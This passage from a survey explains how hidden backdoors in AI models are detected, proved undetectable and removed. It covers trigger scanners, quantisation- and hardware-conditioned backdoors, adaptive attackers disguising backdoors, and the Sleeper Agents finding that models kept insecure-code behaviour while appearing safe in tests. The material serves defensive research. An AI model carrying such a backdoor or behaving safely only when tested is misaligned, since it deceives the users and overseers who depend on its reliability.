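1. **Leak training data.** The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, and lets the model continue. It does this with 510 different settings for how the model picks its next token. Language models memorise some of their training text, and the backdoored models reproduced poisoned examples more closely than clean ones. In the main tests, between 54% and 95% of the leaked outputs contained the trigger, depending on the model family.
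2. **Find repeated strings.** A program groups similar outputs and extracts the pieces of text that recur in them, much as biologists look for recurring patterns in DNA.
3. **Score each candidate.** The scanner puts each piece of text in front of a few ordinary prompts and measures how the model reacts.
4. **Test the best ten.** The scanner adds each of the ten best candidates to a set of prompts and checks whether the model's behaviour changes sharply.

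The score in the third step combines three measurements, where a, b and c are fixed numbers that set how much each one counts:

score = a × attention + b × entropy + c × log-probability of the usual answer

The attention term measures how much the rest of the prompt draws on the candidate. In backdoored models, the trigger's tokens drew heavily on each other, while the rest of the prompt drew little on them. Entropy measures how uncertain the model is about its next token. It is 3 bits when eight tokens are equally likely and zero when the model is certain, so a trigger that forces a fixed reply lowers entropy sharply. The last term falls when the candidate makes the model's normal answer unlikely. A trigger tends to lower each of these terms, so a low total is suspicious.

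For backdoors with a fixed payload, the fourth step uses 24 simple questions with different answers, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water. A clean model gives different answers to them. If adding a candidate makes the answers nearly identical, the scanner flags the model.

The scanner can succeed by recovering only part of the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues removed random tokens from a known trigger and found that the remainder often still worked. In the smallest model, a single token set off the backdoor about half the time, though partial triggers worked less well on another model family. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that alternative words can also set off a backdoor, and that the trigger's position in the prompt hardly matters.

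The researchers tested 47 backdoored models with between 270 million and 14 billion weights. The scanner detected 36 of the 41 with a fixed payload (88%) and flagged none of 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the true false-positive rate could be as high as about 21%. The other six backdoored models wrote insecure code when given the trigger, and the scanner detected five of them. In one of those five, the string it recovered looked nothing like the real trigger but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code.

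Two earlier detectors did worse on the same models than their makers had reported. BAIT, which tries to reconstruct the payload instead of the trigger, caught 43% to 92% of the models in three families, while Microsoft's scanner caught 67% to 100%. BAIT did not finish within 24 hours on a fourth family. The other detector, ICLScan, had to be given the payload in advance and still caught fewer.

These results depend on the model having memorised its poisoned data, which the tests made likely. Half of the roughly 2,600 examples used to plant the fixed payload were poisoned. A model pretrained on data containing 250 poisoned documents might reveal much less. Zeng and colleagues edited the weights directly, without any poisoned training text, so their models would have none to leak in the first step.

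Bullwinkel and colleagues also note that they mainly studied fixed triggers, and that an attacker could train a model to ignore inputs that only nearly match the trigger. Microsoft adds that the scanner works less well when the payload varies, may miss triggers planted to identify a model, and cannot check a model available only through an online service. The company recommends the scanner as one part of a wider defence.

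### Trying every token

If a trigger is a single token, a defender can try every token in the model's vocabulary. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested this on about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion weights. They assumed the defender knows which behaviour to worry about, such as answering harmful requests, but has no training data or reference model.

The researchers added each of about 24,000 random tokens, plus the real trigger, to some 150 prompts, which took about 3.6 million runs for one model. They then ranked the tokens by how often they produced the unwanted behaviour. The trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. Including the real trigger among the candidates made the test easier than a real search, in which the trigger may be several tokens long or absent from the list.

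Three methods that used trigger inversion never found the planted trigger. They found jailbreaks instead, which are inputs that get past a model's safeguards whether or not it has a backdoor. Jailbreaks also made the token search unreliable. In one model trained to label messages as safe or unsafe, 97% of random tokens changed the label, so ranking first did not distinguish the trigger from other tokens. In another model, the trigger ranked 345th.

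Natural trojans are a problem here again, because a token that works may not have been planted by anybody. Hughes and colleagues had some success separating planted triggers from natural ones by measuring how each token affects the link between the model's weights and the unwanted behaviour. This removed most of the false leads and kept nearly all the planted triggers. Even without this method, a company should not deploy a model that almost any token can jailbreak.

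Some backdoors in the collection had no trigger token. One made a model write negatively about a particular person whenever that person came up. To find it, a defender would have to already suspect that this person was the target, or happen to include them in the tests. Ordinary benchmarks gave only a weak clue. Scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, moved by up to 10% compared with a clean fine-tune, while other scores barely changed. A defender without a matching clean fine-tune would not notice the difference.

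### Feeding a model its own answers

Self-feeding only requires sending text to the model, while Microsoft's scanner and the token search need the model's files or millions of runs. In *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection*, Hasan and Hossain (2026) start with an everyday question, send the model's answer back as the next question, and repeat this up to ten times. They expect the conversation to drift towards the text used to fine-tune the model, including the trigger.

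In one example, a conversation began with a question about Python and turned into vague offers of help. The model generated a request for database credentials at the eighth step and the payload at the ninth.

Hasan and Hossain fine-tuned six models with 3 to 15 billion weights and ran 20 conversations on each. Only 23 of the 120 conversations (19.2%) reached a payload, but those 23 came from five of the six models. Asking the same question ten times worked for just one of the 120 pairs of question and model. If each conversation succeeds with probability π, the chance that at least one of N succeeds is

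1 − (1 − π)ᴺ

With π = 0.05 and N = 20, that probability is 64%. With π = 0.2 and the same N, it is 99%. Repetition helps the defender here, although it did not help the tester with a rare trigger, because π is no longer tiny.

The keyword detector also raised false alarms in two conversations with the same clean model, one of which had merely mentioned surveillance cameras. The method therefore wrongly flagged one clean model in six. Stopping after four steps would have removed both false alarms without missing any of the five models, but the researchers worked this out after seeing the results.

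A bigger weakness is the training data. Backdoor examples made up 80% of it, whereas Hasan and Hossain put realistic attacks at 1% to 3%. When a model receives its own answer in place of a user's message, it tends to write what a user would write next, and most user messages in this training data were triggers. The study did not test models with a realistic amount of poison, and the method may find far less in them. It takes so little compute that it may still be worth trying on a downloaded model, but a clean result would be weak evidence that the model hasn't been tampered with.

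### Watching the model's internal activity

A backdoor may show up in a model's activations before it shows up in the output. A linear probe is a simple detector that multiplies each activation by a learned number and adds up the results. A high total suggests the model is about to misbehave.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarises work in which probes that were not trained on the trigger separated normal from backdoored behaviour with an AUC above 0.99. It warns that a probe may fail on another model family, or against an attacker who trained the backdoor to evade it. A probe also reacts only when the trigger is present, so it is better suited to monitoring a model in use than to approving one beforehand.

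A defender can detect a backdoor's trigger without finding what causes the behaviour. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied backdoors that made models with 1 and 8 billion weights switch languages. Patterns in the activations identified prompts with the trigger almost perfectly, but switching those patterns off did not always disable the backdoor.

To inspect a model before use, a defender needs a signal that appears without the exact trigger. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, get one by training a public model, which they assume is clean, to imitate the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts almost certainly don't contain the trigger, so the imitation learns the normal behaviour and not the hidden one. The defender then gives both models a wide range of new prompts and measures the gap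 between them, adding it up over all layers:

gap(x) = Σ ‖h_imitation(x) − h_suspect(x)‖

Here h(x) is the list of activations at one layer for prompt x. A large gap marks a topic on which the suspect model does something the imitation never learned.

Haselhorst and colleagues tried 518 groups of prompts on eight backdoored models. One backdoor responded to obsessive enthusiasm for a particular series of books. Prompts that only mentioned the books did not trigger it, but they produced the largest gap of all 518 groups, so an auditor would know which topic to investigate. The method helps much less when the trigger is an arbitrary phrase, because there are no related topics that could reveal it. The researchers also placed a few of the groups close to the triggers by hand, and they tested only models with 7 to 9 billion weights.

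Haselhorst and colleagues then acted as an adaptive attacker and trained the book backdoor to keep the gap small. Its success rate fell from 100% to between 13% and 48%, which suggests that hiding from the method damages the backdoor. Hughes and colleagues tried a similar disguise on other backdoors. It nearly destroyed those that switch off refusals, but those that change the tone of an answer still worked about 68% of the time in the smaller models. Neither study settles whether a disguised backdoor could escape this detector, since Haselhorst and colleagues tested only one backdoor and Hughes and colleagues did not run the detector.

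Other researchers try to recover the trigger from inside the model. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried this for triggers that consist of an idea, such as a future date, in cases where they already knew the payload. Their methods worked on simple backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* describes training a poisoned model to state its trigger.

### When precision or hardware is the trigger

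Every method described so far assumes that the model being tested behaves like the one in use. That may be false even if both come from the same file.

The toy neuron shows why. Quantising it, as before, turns its weights of 0.8 and −0.5 into 0.75 and −0.5. With inputs of 1 and 1.55, the original gives 0.8 − 0.775 = 0.025, so the program approves the request. The quantised copy gives 0.75 − 0.775 = −0.025, so the program refuses it. The decision changed without any tampering because the original result was close enough to zero for rounding to change its sign.

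An attacker can turn the differences that quantisation introduces into a backdoor. Researchers have demonstrated models that behave normally at full precision and misbehave once a user quantises them. A signature on the published file would still be valid. Repeating the quantisation to check the smaller copy would not reveal the backdoor either, because the rounding is correct and both copies would match.

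Hardware can cause differences too, though usually smaller ones. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digit. Different processors and software add in different orders. If two tokens are almost equally likely, this small difference can change which one the model writes, and the rest of the answer may then differ. In principle, an attacker could prepare a model to misbehave on one type of processor and pass its tests on another.

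The p in the earlier calculation is zero for a tester who uses the wrong precision or processor, so no number of tests will help. With the right ones, p may be close to 1, and a handful of tests could be enough. Defenders should therefore test the same quantised file, adapter, processor type and serving software that the organisation will use. For an agent, this includes the program around the model, since Syros and colleagues built a backdoor that worked in only one such program.

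*You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites research in which fine-tuning the model was itself the trigger, so a company that tests a downloaded model and then trains it on its own data has to test it again. The company can also run the versions from before and after a change on the same prompts and compare their token probabilities, as Bulut did with a base model and its fine-tune. Quantisation normally causes many small shifts in these probabilities, so a large shift towards one web address or command would be worth investigating.

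An attacker can combine the two kinds of condition, so that a model misbehaves only when it has been quantised and its input contains a certain phrase. A tester then has to run the model in the right configuration and also find the phrase.

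## Proofs that some backdoors cannot be detected

All the detectors described so far have weaknesses, and researchers may fix some of them. But cryptographers have proved that, for certain kinds of model, an attacker could build a backdoor that no test will ever find. These proofs cover only particular models, attackers and kinds of misbehaviour, so they do not prove that inspecting models is futile.

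### What "undetectable" means

People often call a backdoor undetectable when it has only evaded several existing detectors. Khilar's method for reading triggers from weights failed on eight models trained to evade it, but in all eight the trigger ranked first in at least one of the individual places the method examined. A different test might therefore have found it.

The cryptographic definition covers every possible test, including ones nobody has invented. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, compare two ways of producing a model. One is honest training. The other is the attacker's procedure, which also produces a secret key for using the backdoor. Both involve random choices, such as the starting weights, so each can produce many different models. The backdoor is undetectable if no test can tell which procedure a given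 model came from noticeably better than by guessing. A test's advantage measures how much better it does:

advantage = | chance of flagging a backdoored model − chance of flagging a clean one |

This is the gap between the test's true-positive and false-positive rates. It is 1 for a perfect detector and 0 for a coin toss.

The strength of the definition depends on what the detector has access to. A black-box detector can only send inputs to the model and read the outputs, while a white-box detector has all the weights. A white-box detector can also run the model, so a backdoor that no white-box detector can find is one that no black-box detector can find.

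Whether a backdoor can be detected also depends on how much computing the detector can do. A backdoor is computationally undetectable if no efficient test can detect it, meaning no test whose running time grows at a manageable rate as the model grows. A slower test might still work. Trying every possible 256-bit key, for example, would eventually find the right one, but could take about 10⁷⁷ attempts. A backdoor is statistically undetectable if no test can detect it, however long the test runs.

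Proofs that no efficient test can detect a backdoor rely on the assumption that certain mathematical problems are hard to solve, as most encryption does. They also describe what happens as models grow, and may not establish how large a model must be before every practical test fails.

### How total variation distance limits a detector

To prove that no test exists, researchers measure how much the two procedures differ in the models they produce. The usual measure is total variation distance. If P(m) and Q(m) are the chances that honest and backdoored training produce model m, the distance is

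ε = ½ Σ |P(m) − Q(m)|

where the sum covers every model that either procedure could produce. Suppose there are only three:

| Model | Chance under honest training | Chance under backdoored training |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.30 |

The distance is ½ × (0.10 + 0 + 0.10) = 0.10. The best detector flags C and passes A. Seeing B provides no information, so suppose the detector passes it too. It then flags 30% of backdoored models and 20% of clean ones. If clean and backdoored models are equally common, it is right in ½ × 0.30 + ½ × 0.80 = 55% of cases.

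The same limit applies to any detector. With clean and backdoored models equally likely,

accuracy = ½ + ½ × (true-positive rate − false-positive rate) ≤ ½ + ε/2

At a distance of 0.1, accuracy cannot exceed 55%, and at 0.01 it cannot exceed 50.5%. More computing power does not raise these limits, because the two procedures produce many of the same models equally often.

Even at a small distance such as ε = 0.1, a test could in principle catch one backdoored model in ten with no false alarms. Most attacks in the experiments had much larger distances. For instance, the true-positive and false-positive rates of Zeng and colleagues' trained detector imply a distance of roughly 0.8 or more.

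### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of a bank that hires a company to train a model for approving loans. The bank can check the model's accuracy on past applications, but a dishonest company could still plant a backdoor that lets it get any application approved by changing a few minor details, and sell this service to applicants.

One of their theorems applies to any classifier, but it hides the backdoor only from detectors that can query the model without reading its weights. It assumes that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, as digital signatures also require. Without the backdoor's secret key, no efficient procedure can find even one input on which the backdoored model and the original disagree. Reading the weights may reveal that a backdoor is there, but it does not make such an input feasible to find. Collecting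 inputs that have triggered the backdoor does not help anyone make new ones.

Another theorem shows that no efficient white-box detector can find the backdoor, even with all the weights and the training data, but it covers only two kinds of simple network. Each has one hidden layer, whose random weights stay fixed during training. The attacker runs the agreed training program on the customer's own data and tampers only with the random numbers it uses. The customer would therefore need evidence of where the random numbers came from, as well as a record proving that the supplier used the right program and data.

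For one kind of network, the proof assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard, as does encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. For the other kind, it assumes that nobody can efficiently detect a group of points that are all linked to each other when the remaining links are random.

Goldwasser and colleagues call the white-box result a proof of concept. Developers normally start from random weights and then train every layer, and the theorem does not show that the backdoor would survive this training. Anyone who sees one triggered input can also work out how to trigger the backdoor on other inputs.

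### A backdoor that even unlimited computing cannot reliably detect

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, removed the limit on the detector's computing power and extended the white-box result to networks with many layers. Their theorem has three conditions:

- The first layer is a fixed table of random numbers that compresses n inputs into a smaller number, m. Training never changes it.
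- The rest of the network is bi-Lipschitz, which means that it roughly preserves distances. If two of its inputs are a distance d apart, its outputs are between αd and βd apart, for fixed positive numbers α and β. It cannot merge different inputs or greatly magnify tiny differences.
- The model's inputs are whole numbers from a limited range, such as pixel brightness from 0 to 255.

Under these conditions, an attacker who controls how the first layer is generated can plant a backdoor while keeping the total variation distance between honest and backdoored models to at most about √(m/n), leaving out constants and logarithms. If the first layer compresses a million inputs (n) into 10,000 numbers (m), this rough formula gives a distance of 0.1, which caps a detector's accuracy at 55%. The limit is nearly exact, because Bogdanov and colleagues also describe an efficient test with an advantage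 of about that size. A detector can therefore do slightly better than guessing, by a margin that shrinks as the compression increases.

Someone who holds the key can take any input and produce a different one for which the model gives almost the same output. The holder cannot choose that output or make the model issue a command. In a demonstration, the researchers trained a network to turn pictures of clothing into lists of numbers, with similar lists for similar items. They then used the key to produce an altered picture of an ankle boot. Its list was closer to the original picture's list than the list for another ankle boot was. In a system that uses such lists to match images, this could cause a false match.

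Honestly trained models of this kind also contain such pairs of inputs, so finding one by exhaustive search would not prove tampering. But the attacker knows a pair that nobody else can find efficiently, if lattice problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. In small tests on a single layer with 100 inputs, the outputs of the planted pair were hundreds of millions of times closer together than those of the best pair that three search methods found. An honest developer could use the same kind of secret to prove who trained a model.

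The clothing demonstration does not have a strong guarantee. Its first layer compressed 784 inputs into 256 numbers, for which the rough formula gives a distance of 0.57. At that distance, a detector could be right up to 79% of the time. The researchers left the exact distance for later work. They also avoided an ordinary classifier, because its later layers usually compress the image data to choose among ten classes, which would break the second condition.

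### What researchers have proved about modern image models

Two papers from May 2026 apply the idea to networks closer to those people use. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan et al., 2026) studies already trained image classifiers, including two standard designs, convolutional networks and Vision Transformers. It proves that no efficient white-box test can distinguish its backdoored model from a clean reference. The proof assumes that it is hard to detect a faint pattern confined to a few unknown coordinates of otherwise random data.

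The clean reference, however, is a copy of the original classifier with random noise added to some of its weights. Choudhary and colleagues argue that this is fair. If the original scores each of its chosen answers far enough above the alternatives, the noisy copy gives the same answers, so a good detector should accept it as clean. Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, object that ordinary training would not produce such weights. This matters in practice because a model hub that has the original could refuse any copy with unexplained noise, backdoored or not. The theorem is more relevant when the attacker trained the original and never published it.

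The experiments by Choudhary and colleagues are separate from the proof. Across nine combinations of network and dataset, three existing detectors had an average advantage of 0.12. The backdoor also reduced accuracy on ordinary images by 1.5 to about 8 percentage points, and a customer who knew the original model's accuracy might notice the drop.

Eggen and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that their backdoor is infeasible to detect in practice. It strengthens a direction that the network has already learned for telling two classes apart. Detecting it would require deciding whether the resulting weights came from honest training, and nobody has an exact description of the weights that honest training produces. They tested the backdoor on two modern designs against five defences, and none stopped it without making the model unusable, though a different test might still detect it.

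### Whether the proofs make inspection futile

For a theorem to rule out a particular inspection, the model, the attacker and the misbehaviour all have to match. The results differ in what the attacker must control and what the backdoor can do:

| Result | What the attacker controls | What the backdoor does |
|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, black-box | The finished classifier | Changes the verdict on a slightly altered input |
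| Goldwasser and colleagues, white-box | The random numbers used in training | Changes the verdict on a slightly altered input |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | The random first layer | Gives two different inputs almost the same output |
| Choudhary and colleagues | The finished weights | Puts altered images in a chosen class |
| Eggen and colleagues (conjecture) | The training service and the finished weights | Moves altered images from one class to another |

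None of these results covers a hidden command in a large language model. The white-box theorems of 2022 and July 2026 require a fixed random first layer, which large language models do not have, and a command is a sequence of tokens rather than a single classification.

Two other theoretical results do concern language models. Bogdanov and colleagues describe work by Kalavasis and others that relies on obfuscation, which scrambles a program so that it still works but reveals little about how. The method is far from practical, and even the models without a backdoor must contain scrambled programs for the proof to hold. Draguns and others built language model backdoors that no efficient search can trigger without the key, but Eggen and colleagues note that this does not fully hide the backdoor from someone who examines the weights. There is therefore no proof that a hidden command in an ordinarily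 trained language model is undetectable, or that inspection will find it.

The attacker also needs considerable access. A company that trains models for others has enough, and an insider or someone who uploads their own model to a hub may too. A person who can only slip examples into someone else's training data does not. Khilar similarly distinguishes attackers who construct the weights from those who must rely on poisoned data.

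The white-box theorems also don't help an attacker who alters a file after its publisher has signed it. They concern whether a model could have come from honest training, while someone with the publisher's hash only needs to check that the file matches it. The theorems matter most when the customer distrusts whoever trained the model, because there may never have been a clean version to compare it with.

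### When a defender can recognise the trigger

A defender who cannot tell whether a model has a backdoor may still be able to recognise the trigger when it arrives. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a clean model and the distribution of inputs it will receive.
2. A random draw from those inputs selects the trigger.
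3. The attacker makes a backdoored model that gives a different answer to the trigger but disagrees with the clean model on at most a share ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either the clean model with a random input or the backdoored model with the trigger, and has to say which.

The random draw is essential. If attackers could choose the trigger themselves, they could make the two cases look the same.

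With unlimited computing power, the defender's best chance of winning is about 1 − c × d × ε, and never less than one half. Here c is a constant and d is the VC dimension, which measures how flexible a type of model is. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs for which models of that type can produce every possible combination of yes-or-no answers. If d is 1,000 and the backdoor affects one input in a million, then d × ε is 0.001 and the defender should nearly always win. If the type of model is much more flexible, the same backdoor could be impossible to catch reliably.

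In this game, a rare trigger is harder to find by testing than a common one, but easier to catch when it appears. The defender trains new models on the suspect model's answers to ordinary inputs. These inputs rarely include one that sets off the backdoor, so most of the new models learn the normal behaviour. The defender then has them vote on the input in question. If the suspect model's answer differs from the majority's, the input is probably the trigger. Haselhorst and colleagues used a similar idea in their imitation model, which learned only a suspect's normal behaviour.

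This defence is efficient for any type of model that has an efficient training method with guaranteed accuracy. Examining how a model reached its answer is sometimes faster than learning to imitate it. For example, a decision tree reaches its answer through a series of yes-or-no questions, and a backdoor that affects very few inputs has to sit at the end of an unusually long series. If all inputs are equally likely, the defender can just run the tree once and count the questions.

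Christiano and colleagues also prove that backdoors in a very broad class of programs can be undetectable if secure obfuscation is possible. An attacker can scramble the backdoored program so well that no efficient defender does noticeably better than guessing, even when given the trigger. They think ordinary training is unlikely to produce their scrambled program, but an attacker who writes the weights does not have to rely on training. They add that a defender who had the secret used to build the program could easily detect the backdoor, and they call for research on defenders who know more about how a model was made. Reliable training records might therefore help when the weights alone do not.

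### Why poisoned data cannot hide a rule completely

Attackers who can only poison data also face a limit. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) starts from the fact that a trigger can be a rule that countless inputs satisfy, such as a writing style, rather than a fixed phrase. The defender then needs to recover the rule itself, because an attacker whose known triggers are blocked can write new ones.

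Kaneko proves that no rule can be both easy to install through poisoned data and infeasible to recover. The proof applies when information about the rule enters training only through the labels that mark which examples should produce the payload. If training succeeds, the model has learned to recognise triggers from those examples. A defender with the same number of labelled examples, drawn from the same kind of inputs, can run the same training and get a model that recognises triggers about as well. A rule that is too hard for the defender to learn from examples is also too hard for the attacker to install this way.

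Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights fitted this prediction. The inputs were lists of 16 numbers, and the attacker kept the rule secret. One rule depended on a single number in the list, while the other combined all 16 in a way that is very hard to learn. With 10,000 triggers in the training data, accuracy on new inputs was as follows, where 50% is chance:

| Secret rule | Attacker's model | Defender's model |
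|---|---|---|
| One number | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| All 16 numbers | 50–51% | 48–51% |

With the harder rule, the attacker's models scored 82% to 87% on their own training examples, but they had memorised the examples without learning the rule. Kaneko also tested three published attacks whose triggers were sentence structures, writing styles or patterns of word choice. The defender's average accuracy was 80% to 88%, close to the attacker's 79% to 90%.

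The theorem does not contradict the proofs of undetectable backdoors, because it does not cover an attacker who edits the weights, controls the random numbers or designs the poisoned inputs around a secret key. It also concerns recovering the rule rather than detecting that a model has a backdoor.

Khilar presents the recovery of triggers from fine-tuned weights as a practical instance of Kaneko's claim. The two results are compatible, but Khilar's method used no examples of the trigger, whereas Kaneko's defender needs as many as the attacker had. Few defenders start with any examples, and Kaneko suggests collecting them by deliberately attacking the model or studying past incidents.

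The defender can sometimes get the examples from the model itself. Kaneko used an existing trigger-inversion method to propose likely triggers, then ran the backdoored model to see which ones worked. Each trigger in this test consisted of one to ten pieces of text that all had to appear together. For triggers with one or two pieces, the defender needed no more examples than with perfect labels. For three to eight pieces, the defender generally needed more, and for ten, most attempts failed even with 10,000 examples. The defender also knew the payload, which made the search easier.

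A few logged incidents would rarely be enough to learn a complicated rule. The defender's accuracy on the one-number rule was only 51% to 59% with 100 triggers, and 67% to 79% with 1,000.

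## Removing or weakening hidden behaviour

A company that finds or suspects a backdoor may want to repair the model instead of replacing it. If it knows the trigger, it can try to remove that particular backdoor. If it only suspects a backdoor, it can modify the whole model in the hope of weakening any hidden behaviour. It can also leave the weights unchanged and clean or block suspicious inputs while the model is in use.

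A good repair makes the model respond to a triggered input as if the trigger were absent, and changes nothing else. Many attempted repairs leave the backdoor working or damage the model's normal abilities.

### Further training on clean data

The simplest way to remove or weaken a backdoor is to fine-tune the model on ordinary examples with good answers. These examples don't contain the trigger, so the training doesn't directly discourage the hidden behaviour. If the backdoor weakens, it does so as a side effect of other changes to the weights.

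The best-known test of whether safety training removes a backdoor is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger, Denison and colleagues. As *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* recounts, they trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave one year and insecure code when it gave the next. They then tried three kinds of safety training: fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful and harmless behaviour, and adversarial training, which searches for prompts that make a model misbehave and trains it not to. None reliably removed the backdoor.

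Adversarial training sometimes made the problem worse. According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), it could teach models to recognise their triggers more precisely, so they looked safe in tests but kept the hidden behaviour. That precision could also make the backdoor harder to detect, because scanners such as Microsoft's work better when part of a trigger is enough to set it off.

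More recent results are mixed. The backdoors that Hu and colleagues planted in pretraining survived the clean training that turned their models into agents, whereas clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor that Souly and colleagues tested. Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, compared five treatments on two models with 4 billion weights. They planted six backdoors in each model, which made it insult the user, refuse a request or insert a secret key into code. Before treatment, the backdoors worked on about 99% of triggered prompts. The table gives the average success rate afterwards:

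| Treatment | Needs the trigger? | Gemma 3 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on clean data | No | 69% | 65% |
| CROW | No | 5% | 63% |
| BD-VAX | No | 38% | 28% |
| Fine-tuning with the trigger added to clean data | Yes | 29% | 30% |
| NEEDLE | Yes | 2% | 5% |

CROW fine-tunes the model while discouraging sharp changes between one layer's activations and the next. It nearly removed the backdoors from Gemma, but the model lost 15% of its performance on standard tests and gave harmful answers more often. BD-VAX creates backdoored copies of the model to identify which parts to suppress.

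The results behind these averages varied widely between backdoors. For clean fine-tuning, the standard deviation was more than 40 percentage points on both models, so success against one backdoor is weak evidence of success against another.

### Deleting a backdoor with a known trigger

A defender who knows the trigger can insert it into ordinary prompts and train the model to answer normally. In tests by Kim and colleagues, this almost eliminated the insults and refusals but left the code backdoors working on 84% to 92% of triggered prompts. The training examples were general instructions, which may explain why the model did not learn to ignore the trigger when writing code. If so, a defender repairing an agent should use examples of the agent's work.

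NEEDLE, the method that Kim and colleagues propose, edits the weights without further training. It compares the model's average activations with and without the trigger to find a direction, b, associated with the backdoor. It then changes the weights so that each edited layer can no longer add anything in that direction. If b has length 1 and a layer's output is h, the basic operation is

h′ = h − (b · h)b

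For example, if b = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (2, 1), then b · h = 2 and h′ = (0.8, −0.6). The new output has no component along b, since 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.

The backdoor's direction overlapped with those the model used to refuse harmful requests. In one test on Gemma, simply removing the direction raised the rate of harmful responses by 14 percentage points. NEEDLE adjusts the edit to preserve four directions linked to refusal, which reduced the increase to about 6 points. It removed the code backdoors completely from both models. It did worst on backdoors that made the model refuse, which still succeeded up to 15.5% of the time, because the edit was designed to preserve much of the same behaviour.

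Trigger inversion can supply a trigger for these methods, but it may find a jailbreak instead, as it did in tests by Hughes and colleagues. Retraining the model against that jailbreak may fix a real weakness but leave the backdoor in place.

### Pruning inactive neurons

Pruning deletes neurons that hardly respond to ordinary inputs, in case a backdoor is using them. The defender usually fine-tunes the model afterwards to recover any lost performance.

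Pruning followed by fine-tuning seems well suited to the attack by Zeng and colleagues, which rewrites neurons that have little effect on ordinary answers. They call it the most closely related defence, but point out that a neuron's low effect on ordinary answers doesn't prove that a particular pruning rule would remove the payload. For instance, the rule might miss an edited neuron that responds to normal text slightly more than the cut-off allows.

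Other backdoors may not have separate neurons that can be deleted. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work in which language-switching backdoors mostly used the same components that normally control the model's output language. Deleting those components would probably damage legitimate translation too.

### Weakening an unknown backdoor

Several studies from 2026 propose planting a second backdoor and then removing it. The defender knows the second trigger, so they can train the model to ignore it. If the two backdoors work in similar ways inside the model, this training may disable the unknown one too. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) found that backdoors for the same task can cause very similar internal changes even when their triggers differ.

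Bouger and colleagues put eight backdoors into models with 1 to 8 billion weights and unlearned them one at a time to see whether removing one also disabled others. In an 8-billion-weight Llama model, unlearning a backdoor that switched the output to German also disabled one that switched it to French. Training on similar text without any triggers had no such effect. However, two backdoors that produced a fixed sentence mostly survived the removal of the others, so a backdoor that makes an agent issue a fixed command might survive too. Each trigger consisted of three unusual words, so the models may have learned only to ignore triggers of that form.

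In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) tested the full treatment on an 8-billion-weight agent whose backdoors deleted files, leaked data or transferred money. Across 115 experiments, planting the second backdoor was enough to erase about 56% of the original backdoors. Some of the others kept working fully or partly. In further cases, the attacker's trigger began to set off the defender's payload, so that payload should be harmless.

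The next step, unlearning the second backdoor, removed most of the original backdoors that had survived the first step. Afterwards, the original backdoor worked less than 5% of the time in 35 of 40 runs. When both triggers were of the same type, such as two place names, no original backdoor survived the first step intact, but a real defender would not know which type the attacker had used. The study covered only one model and one test environment.

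Other methods weaken a backdoor without adding a second one. *Lethe* (2025) merges the suspect model with one trained on a small amount of clean data, which dilutes the backdoor. *Plato's Form* (2026) uses pairs of clean and backdoored models to learn how known backdoors change the weights, then suppresses similar changes in the suspect model. It did little harm to clean models, so a company could apply it to every model without first deciding which ones are suspect. It might miss a backdoor unlike the known examples.

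### Cleaning or rejecting inputs

A defender who blocks the trigger at run time doesn't have to repair the weights. ONION, a 2021 method, deletes words that seem out of place in a sentence. Hasan and Hossain report that it reduced attack success by more than 40% on average in older language models and lowered accuracy on clean inputs by about 1%. It is less suitable for an agent, because file names and commands often look out of place, and deleting part of one could ruin a legitimate task. An attacker can also use an ordinary phrase as the trigger.

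Other defences reject an input if the model responds to it unusually. Reese and colleagues describe one that makes small changes to clean inputs, records the range of the model's responses and rejects any input that produces a response outside that range. A rejected input can't trigger the payload, but a false alarm blocks legitimate work.

### TrojAI's mitigation rounds

The TrojAI programme added removal to its goals in 2022. In its mitigation rounds, NIST gave each team's software a model without saying whether it had a backdoor, sometimes with a few data samples. The software returned a corrected model, in some cases with an input filter, and NIST tested it on clean and triggered inputs. The main score, called fidelity, was

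fidelity = (ASR before − ASR after) / ASR before × accuracy after / accuracy before

ASR is the attack success rate. If a treatment cuts it from 100% to 20% and accuracy falls from 60% to 54%, fidelity is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. For clean models, the first factor is set to 1, so only lost accuracy lowers the score. For language models, NIST measured accuracy with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

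The best image method corrected a model's activations while the model was running. The programme's report gives two scores for it, 0.94 and 0.97. Simple weight pruning scored 0.52. The image method was trained on 288 street-sign recognition networks, half of them backdoored, and few defenders have such a collection for their own kind of model.

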